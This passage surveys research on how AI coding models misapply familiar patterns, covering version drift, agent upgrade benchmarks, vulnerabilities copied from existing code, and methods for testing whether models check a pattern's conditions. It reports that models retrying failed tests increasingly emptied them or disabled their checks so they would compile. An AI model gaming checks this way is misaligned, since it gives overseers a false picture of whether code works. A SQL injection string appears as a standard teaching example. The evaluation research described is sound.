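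Documentation helps a model that doesn't know about a change, but it doesn't always stop the model from reverting to old code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 mostly small, older models the documentation for 270 library changes made after the models were trained. Only 66% of the programs that adopted the change ran. Among those that ignored it, 16.4% used the old function and 42.1% left out the required function.

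### Upgrading a whole project

Coding agents can look up a library's current documentation and run their code, so they should have fewer problems with versions. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *Update from Hell* on 203 real upgrades where an automated tool had changed a version number and a person then had to repair the project's code. The agents started from the project as it was before the upgrade and had an hour to finish. Hidden tests checked the result.

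The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%). The same model completed only 70 in Claude Code, so the software around a model also affects the result. All ten combinations failed the same 65 upgrades. People had completed all 203, but the researchers had selected only upgrades that people had completed, and those people had no one-hour limit.

Two AI models sorted the 1,262 failures by type, and a third settled their disagreements. They labeled 36.5% of the failures as incomplete, because some of the affected code was left unchanged, and 31.5% as code that ran but behaved wrongly. A failure could have more than one label, and the first two models agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.52).

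The failures most similar to misapplied patterns are those where the code ran but behaved wrongly. In one upgrade, the new release of a database tool stops with an overflow error when a program adds 1 to the largest whole number that fits in 64 bits, and the project has to do the same. An agent that updates only names and types will produce code that compiles but still handles the sum the old way.

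Some failures may reflect problems with the hidden tests more than with the agents. In one task, a library for connecting to GitLab, a code-hosting service, changed its IDs from the type `int` to `int64`. Two agents updated part of the project but converted the IDs back to `int` in a helper function. Both failed because the hidden test required `int64` throughout. However, the library's migration guide allows this conversion, so the agents' code may have worked.

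Agents did better when given short instructions to read the migration documentation, update the affected code throughout the project and test the result. With these instructions, the two best combinations completed about 115 and 105 upgrades, up from 100 and 99.

Agents have more trouble when nothing visibly fails. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), agents repaired tests that failed after a program changed, but overlooked outdated tests that still passed. An agent could miss the lodash call for the same reason, unless one of the project's tests checks the number of items.

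### Input from strangers

Some code is safe only if its input comes from a trusted source. This line builds a command that looks up a customer's orders in a database:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

The line works if `name` always comes from a fixed list inside the program. But if website visitors can type the name, one could enter `' OR '1'='1`. The condition then becomes `customer = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the visitor sees everyone's orders. This attack is called *SQL injection*. The usual defence is to send the name to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as text. Whether the line is safe depends on where the name comes from, which the line doesn't show.

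Early work by Pearce and colleagues, cited in *VibeGuard* (2026), found that GitHub Copilot wrote vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive situations. Reports conflict on how much models have improved since. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples failed and newer models did no better. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which newer models wrote fewer vulnerabilities, though still a considerable number.

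Sun and colleagues tested recent agents on 20 places in five widely used C and C++ projects where a serious memory fault had once occurred. They removed the code at each place and had agents write it again from a description. Each task came in two versions, much like a twin pair, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety checks. One such check is making sure that data fit into the memory set aside for them. The researchers then ran the program on an input known to trigger the original fault.

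GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the fault in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe and in 42% when it was unsafe. Across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points, and the smallest difference was 25 points.

The effect was much weaker in another experiment, where agents didn't need the existing code. Three agents wrote new web applications in a folder that already contained unrelated ones. Compared with an empty folder, the share of results that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing applications were insecure, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

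The agents usually knew enough to avoid the mistake. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the fault in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own method is weak evidence, as Claude's explanation of addition showed, but here the experiment had already established that the similar code affected the result.

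A warning not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed but did not close the gap in the C and C++ projects. In the web applications, agents given this warning benefited less from secure examples than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning apparently made the agents that received it rely less on all existing code instead of helping them tell good examples from bad ones.

The similar code in this study was already faulty in its original place, whereas the database line above can be right in one program and wrong in another. In both cases, a programmer has to check whether the input could be dangerous before reusing the code. The researchers picked places that had similar code nearby, so the 35-point difference does not estimate how often agents make this mistake at work. Programmers also copy from the code around them, and the study did not measure how often they would have copied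 the same faults.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. Without the same figure for human-written files, we can't tell whether this is high. *VibeGuard* cites a comparison by the code-review company CodeRabbit that found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code. That figure covers issues of every kind, so it doesn't show how many involved misplaced trust.

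The request may also omit the condition. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examines programs that people have an agent build from a description, often without reading the code. The agent then decides which inputs the program should trust. If the user never said that strangers would use the program, a vulnerability may come from the agent wrongly guessing how it would be used, rather than from ignorance of the danger.

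### Why projects reject agents' changes

On sites such as GitHub, a programmer or an agent proposes a change to a project as a *pull request*, which maintainers can accept or reject. Maintainers often give no reason for rejecting agents' work, which limits how much these rejections can reveal about misapplied patterns.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents. Only 35.7% showed signs of a technical failure, such as a failing test. Another 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, such as being duplicates, and the remaining 33.1% had no identifiable reason for rejection. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sampled 600 such pull requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful human review. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were rejected for different reasons than people's, but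 67.9% of the rejections in its sample came without clear feedback.

A few cases resemble a misapplied pattern. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a pull request meant to make a program faster. Its changes were technically correct, but the maintainers closed it because the changes did not affect the parts that were slowing the program down. Rejections for solving the wrong problem or making an unnecessary change were rare, at 2.2%.

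Projects also depend on assumptions that are written down only in their tests, if anywhere. *TensorBench* (2026) measured how often agents' changes to a software framework broke at least one existing test. The share fell from 27.1% for Claude 4.6 to 16.1% for Claude 4.7. For OpenAI's Codex, it rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in version 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in version 5.5. Codex completed more tasks with each version, so an agent can get better at its assigned tasks while breaking other parts of the project more often. These figures include every kind of mistake that breaks a test, but they miss violations of assumptions that no test checks.

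*LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) compared tests that four models wrote for two C++ database systems. LevelDB is public and probably in the training data, while SAP HANA's code is private. The researchers used mutation testing, which deliberately adds faults to code, to measure how many faults the tests detected. Working from source code alone, all four models scored 100% on LevelDB, but the best score on SAP HANA was 10.3%. Adding files that described the surrounding code raised the best SAP HANA score to 25.1%.

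This contrast is only indirect evidence about misapplied patterns. The SAP HANA component is more complex than LevelDB and has more than three times as many lines, so lack of familiarity is not the only possible explanation. The perfect scores are also hard to interpret. One model's tests ran only 63% of LevelDB's lines. A test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs, so that model's score probably leaves out faults in the other lines.

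When a test for SAP HANA did not compile, the model received the error and could try again up to ten times. As the attempts went on, models increasingly got tests to compile by emptying them or disabling their checks. Removing the line that causes an error is a reasonable repair only if the line isn't needed, and a test needs its checks to verify the code's behavior.

### Twice as many pull requests

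If AI-written code often broke real projects, a company that relied heavily on it should have to undo more of its work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied such a company, which set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

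There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were *reverts* (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This comparison with human work is better than in most field studies because the same developers had worked at the same company before they used AI.

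The revert share, the percentage of new pull requests that are reverts, is a loose measure of mistakes. It doesn't track whether a particular AI-written change was later undone, and it can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that a developer's reverts increased 1.4-fold with AI use while all pull requests increased 1.8-fold. A developer who had made 100 pull requests, including two reverts, would then make 180, including about 2.8 reverts, so the share would fall from 2% to about 1.6%. Bug fixes increased 2.6-fold, more than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

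A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and decide to undo the whole change. Developers may instead fix it in a later pull request, or they may not notice it, as with a search that misses some values or a vulnerable database query that no one has attacked yet. Luo and colleagues mention an automated library upgrade at Spotify in September 2026 that passed the company's safety checks but failed after release and affected users. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

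The share of pull requests with any human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. It may have caught some faults that people would have found, but the study did not measure how well it worked.

Code review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, where review rates for AI-assisted pull requests and others typically differed by 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted work and to 46% for other work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human pull requests in the same projects and found that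 most of the AI ones received no review.

Review and testing remove some mistakes before anyone can count them in finished code, so a good record may reflect the whole process rather than the model. The mistakes they miss stay in the code without appearing in any record. Developers also choose which tasks to give to AI, and may keep the ones with difficult conditions for themselves.

Even after someone finds and fixes a bug, it is seldom clear why the agent wrote it. If an agent leaves the old lodash call in place, it may not know that the function changed, may not have looked up the version, or may have copied the call from another file. The finished code is the same in all three cases. Sun and colleagues could identify the influence of existing code because they changed that code and kept the task the same, which is impossible with a record of past pull requests.

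## How to test whether a system checks a pattern's conditions

Since finished code rarely reveals why a model wrote it, finding out whether the model checks a condition takes an experiment with twin pairs.

### A procedure

1. Choose a pattern and one of its validity conditions, such as binary search and a list in ascending order.
2. Write twin pairs in which the condition holds in the original and fails in the changed version. Change as few words as possible.
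3. Work out in advance what the old pattern would give for each changed twin, and make sure that it differs from the correct answer.
4. For each original, write a control edit that also changes the answer but leaves the condition true. It should be as hard as the changed twin. Testers can compare the number of steps in the two solutions, or time people who haven't seen the original.
5. Have people or programs solve every version without seeing the answer key, and remove any item on which they disagree with it.
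6. Give the model each version in a separate conversation, with the same instructions, tools and length limit, and score the answers.

In a programming task, the old answer is a program, so the tester can run it. The table shows what the `find` function from the first binary search example returns in each version.

| Version | Test | Correct result | Old program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: ascending order | find 1 in [1, 3, 5, 7, 9] | 0 | 0 |
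| Changed twin: descending order | find 1 in [9, 7, 5, 3, 1] | 4 | −1 |
| Control: ascending order, positions counted from 1 | find 1 in [1, 3, 5, 7, 9] | 1 | 0 |

A model that overlooks small edits will fail both the changed twin and the control. A model that reads the edits but doesn't connect the order of the list with binary search will fail only the changed twin.

Three scores summarise the results:

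- The *failure rate* is the number of changed twins the model fails, divided by the number of originals it solved. It leaves out pairs whose original the model failed, because they can't show whether it checks the condition.
- The *reversion share* is the number of reversions divided by the number of failed changed twins. In programming, testers can count the programs that fail the changed twin's tests but pass the original's, which the index of harmful memorisation does not do.
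- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound problems that the model rejects as flawed. It matters most when some changed twins have no answer, and the model then also needs a clear way to report a flaw, such as a "flawed" status.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model receives 100 pairs and solves 90 of the originals. Of the 90 changed twins that go with them, it fails 30, and 18 of these failures are reversions. It also fails 22 of the 90 control edits. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

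The failure rate is 30/90, or 33.3%, and the reversion share is 18/30, or 60%. Another 90 pairs of the same kind would give slightly different results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all similar questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of

0.333 ± 1.96 × √(0.333 × 0.667 / 90) = 0.333 ± 0.097,

or about 24% to 43%. This formula is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that with fewer than a few hundred questions it usually makes the interval too narrow. The problem is easiest to see when a model makes no mistakes. With no false alarms in 30 sound problems, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the tester were certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to about 11%.

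The model also failed 24.4% of the control edits, where the old pattern was still valid, so the 33.3% does not mean that it misapplied a pattern in a third of the pairs. The two rates differ by 8.9 percentage points, or 8 pairs out of 90.

The tester has to look at individual pairs to judge whether chance could explain this difference. Suppose the model failed both edits in 12 pairs, only the changed twin in 18, only the control in 10, and neither in 50. *McNemar's exact test*, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models on the same Yiddish words, ignores the pairs in which both results are the same, leaving 28. If the two edits were equally likely to make the model fail, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would then happen about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence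 interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 20 percentage points.

The totals alone are not enough for this test. If the model had failed both edits in 20 pairs, it would have failed only the changed twin in 10 and only the control in 2. The totals would still be 30 and 22, but a split as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen by chance only 4% of the time. Others therefore cannot run the test if researchers publish only average scores. With the first set of numbers, a tester would need about 300 solved originals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.9 points.

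The 18 reversions to the original's answer are stronger evidence. Suppose only one of the model's 22 control failures was a reversion, and it came from a different pair than the other 18. The probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is less than 0.0001, so coincidence is unlikely. Verbatim recall is also unlikely, because it would have produced the old answer on the control edits too. The best explanation is that the model used the pattern without checking the condition in about 20% of the pairs whose original it solved.

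The model reverted to the old answer on 18 changed twins. The changed twins produced only 8 extra failures, a figure that estimates how much worse the model did because the condition no longer held. This figure can be smaller than 18 because the model might have failed some of those 18 twins anyway, through a calculation error, if it hadn't reverted.

The same test gave a clear result for a real model in *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026), which examined whether models silently repair gaps and overlaps in published grading schemes. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stopped repairing 23 of 40 items and started repairing one. A 23-to-1 split would happen by chance about three times in a million. Eight replies had reached the length limit, but the result held when the paper scored them the opposite way.

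### Added difficulty, ambiguity and chance

A model's score may drop after a rule change because the new rule is harder to use, rather than because the model is stuck on the old one. In *ArgGYM* (2026), a small model judged competing arguments under one of two rules for comparing their strength, called last-link and weakest-link. It solved 55.0% of the problems written for the last-link rule, but only 30.0% when the researchers switched the same problems to the weakest-link rule. When they made the opposite switch, its score on problems written for the weakest-link rule rose from 23.3% to 41.7%, so the weakest-link rule was probably just harder. Where possible, testers should therefore make an edit in both directions and also add control edits.

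Ambiguous wording in a test problem can cause a reasonable answer to be counted as a failure. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a programming rule that "invalid input", including "type violations", must cause an error. The rule did not list the inputs it covered, so two models supplied their own interpretations, and their programs broke another rule about preserving a number's type. A tester can avoid this by listing the inputs, or by having several people solve the problem from its wording alone.

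Contamination mainly affects the originals. A model may solve an original from memory and then fail its changed twin because it could never do that kind of problem. Such a model should also fail the control edit, which helps identify these cases. As a further check, testers can repeat the edits on problems written after the model's release, as Chen and colleagues did with software projects. Once someone publishes the changed twins, later models may learn their answers, so a better score is no longer evidence that a model checks the condition.

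When a test edits only problems the model has already solved, chance also makes the model look worse on the edited versions than it is. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would solve about 90 of 100 originals, but it would fail about nine of those 90 if it received them again, unedited. The control edits are subject to the same chance failures, so they are a better baseline than the originals.

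Asking each question several times reduces this noise. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, Miller calculates that asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Repeats can remove at most two thirds of the variance in this case, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Five answers to each of 90 questions are not 450 independent results, so *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, groups answers by question when it estimates the error. Pairs built from one template need to be grouped in the same way. On two public tests with groups of related questions, Miller found that the true margin of error was about two or three times the usual estimate.

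Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, because this can change the behaviour under test. The amount of noise differs between tests. In *KWBench* (2026), a model's best and worst scores across three runs were typically 1 to 3 percentage points apart. Opus 5's results on the flawed engineering problems varied far more across Yang and Wang's runs.

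### Impossible crossings and very long answers

A well-known dispute from 2025 shows how wrong answer keys, answer formats and tool access can affect a conclusion. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. Two of them attracted most of the criticism:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
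- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had to list every move. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

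Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, correctly objected that the study had included puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Any model that replied that these puzzles had no solution would have scored zero. Anyone could have checked this objection beforehand. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements, which a computer can search in an instant.

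Lawsen's second objection was that long solutions might not fit within the 64,000-token limit. At his estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so no model could have passed with 13 or more. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the failures began well before the limit, and argues that the models cut their answers short even though they had room to continue.

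In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They replied that their main findings still held. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, which neither a length limit nor a decision to stop early can explain. Random slips at a constant rate don't explain it well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, so at that rate it would usually have got much further than move 40. Models also failed at crossings with only three pairs, which take 11 moves.

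*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent replication, supports parts of both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer was long, but it still struggled from about eight disks. When given only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, however, it had little trouble with three pairs and reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

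The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. It breaks no rule because actors are never separated from their own agents. The hardest puzzles for Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four or five pairs, but the boat held three people, too few for this routine. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

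The two sides also disagreed about tools and answer formats. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. A tester has to decide whether to measure if a model can produce the algorithm, which writing the program shows, or if it can carry out the algorithm, which listing the moves shows. Testers should also count formatting errors separately, because a test that scores unreadable answers as zero, as *TempoBench* (2025) does, penalises a model for its formatting as well as its reasoning.

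Neither format shows whether a model checks a condition, because the usual algorithm is valid in every ordinary Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A twin pair could test this if one puzzle had a new rule forbidding moves between the two outer pegs. With three disks, the usual solution breaks that rule on its first move, and the shortest correct solution has 26 moves instead of 7. The ordinary five-disk puzzle takes 31 moves, so it would be a reasonable control for length. A program could check every answer.

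### Stating a rule and applying it

A model that misapplies a pattern may still state the pattern's condition correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues measured this kind of gap for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They reason that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can usually recognise one. They use the term *keystone* for a set of questions that only a person who understands the concept could answer correctly. If a model passes the keystone but then misuses the concept, they call its understanding a "potemkin", after the fake Potemkin villages.

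Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write their own, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. The table covers only concepts a model defined correctly.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
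|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification. Guessing between "yes" and "no" is wrong half the time, so a doubled rate of 1 is what guessing would produce. A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. It halves all three columns to undo this, but only the classification figures had been doubled.

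The post's other objections are harder to answer. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study did not test people, so the size of the human gap is unknown. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but examples can't establish a rate. Some of the answer keys depend on judgement. For psychological biases, the models classified 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired experts supplied the correct labels.

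A second experiment needs no answer key. The researchers asked a model to produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 1.5% (these rates are half the reported scores, which were doubled). A contradiction means at least one of the two answers was wrong, but a model can also agree with itself and be wrong both times.

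Newer models can still overlook a missing condition in a familiar definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that had been deliberately made false, sometimes by leaving out an essential part. "Standby redundancy", for example, means having a spare component that takes over when the main one fails. When the definition no longer mentioned the failure, GPT-5.2 filled in the missing condition in its reasoning and then accepted the incomplete definition as correct. In 78 cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning on, accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. This count leaves out disagreements in the other direction, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse at the task overall.

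The same approach can locate the cause of a misapplied pattern. A tester can choose an unsorted list and, in three separate conversations, ask a model to state what binary search requires of a list, to say whether the chosen list meets that requirement, and to write code that searches it. A wrong first answer suggests that the model never learned the condition, and a wrong second answer suggests that it can't detect when the condition fails. If both answers are right but the code uses binary search, the model has the knowledge and didn't use it. The conversations must be separate because a question about the condition is also a hint to check it.

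### Assumptions written as checks

In programming, a model can write down its assumptions in a form that a computer can test. Python's `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false:

```python
def find_checked(items, target):
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(items, items[1:]))
    return find(items, target)
```

The second line compares each item with the next. Given the unsorted list [7, 1, 5, 9, 3], in which the original function failed to find the 1, the new function stops with an error as soon as it compares 7 with 1. Programmers can leave this slow check on during testing and have Python skip it afterwards.

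A tester can run such a check on both members of a twin pair. A good check passes on the original's data and fails on the changed twin's. The results are more precise evidence than an explanation in words, although asking for a check also prompts the model to look for conditions.

*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) studied how well models write such checks from a description of a function. One function returns the largest prime factor of a number n, where n must be greater than 1 and not prime. When researchers asked a model only for a check on the result, it left out these conditions. CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a check fails, then reported a fault for n = 1, although the function was correct for every number it was meant to handle.

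The researchers instead asked for both *preconditions*, which restrict the input, and *postconditions*, which restrict the result. They call a set of checks *sound* if it accepts only valid inputs and never rejects a correct program. The table shows the share of sets that were sound on 164 small Python tasks, with one attempt each.

| Model | Postconditions only | Preconditions and postconditions |
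|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 13.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 11.5% | 66.7% |

Most of this gap comes from what the models were asked. A model asked to describe only the result had little reason to mention the input, and when the researchers supplied the correct preconditions in both cases, the gap shrank to about 10 points. When asked for preconditions, the models wrote ones that admitted invalid inputs in only about 10% to 12% of cases, which is more informative than the gap. These figures are slightly optimistic, because a set of preconditions counted as sound if CrossHair found no problem within 60 seconds, which is not a proof.

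A precondition that rejects every input is sound, because no input can lead to a failure, but it is useless. Richter and Wehrheim therefore also ran the checks on faulty versions of each program. Of GPT-5's sound sets, 29.9% allowed CrossHair to catch every faulty version. The opposite mistake is a precondition that accepts every input. *VERINA* (2025) gives an example in which the description stated several limits on the input, but a model's precondition was "True". Testers can catch both mistakes by trying valid and invalid inputs, which *VeriScale* (2026) has a model generate for this purpose.

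A correct precondition still has to hold wherever a program uses the function. In an example from *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), a function reads four bytes from a given memory address. A model first proposes that the address must not be empty. A checking tool then finds a case that meets this condition but has fewer than four readable bytes, so the precondition is too weak. The system also checks whether any code in the project that calls the function could cause the failure. For binary search, this would mean tracing each list back to the code that created it to see whether that code sorts it.

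If a model writes checks before the code, they can guide the code as well as test it. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) cites research in which models, especially weaker ones, wrote more accurate programs when given preconditions and postconditions. It also warns that when a model writes the conditions itself, an error in them can carry over into the code. If the model wrongly assumes that a list is sorted, a precondition will expose the mistake when the program runs on an unsorted list. A missing postcondition is harder to notice. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) points out that a verifier can prove a program correct against conditions that barely describe its task, such as only that it never reads outside its memory. Its system therefore compares the proved conditions with the original request and rejects any set that doesn't relate the program's output to its input.
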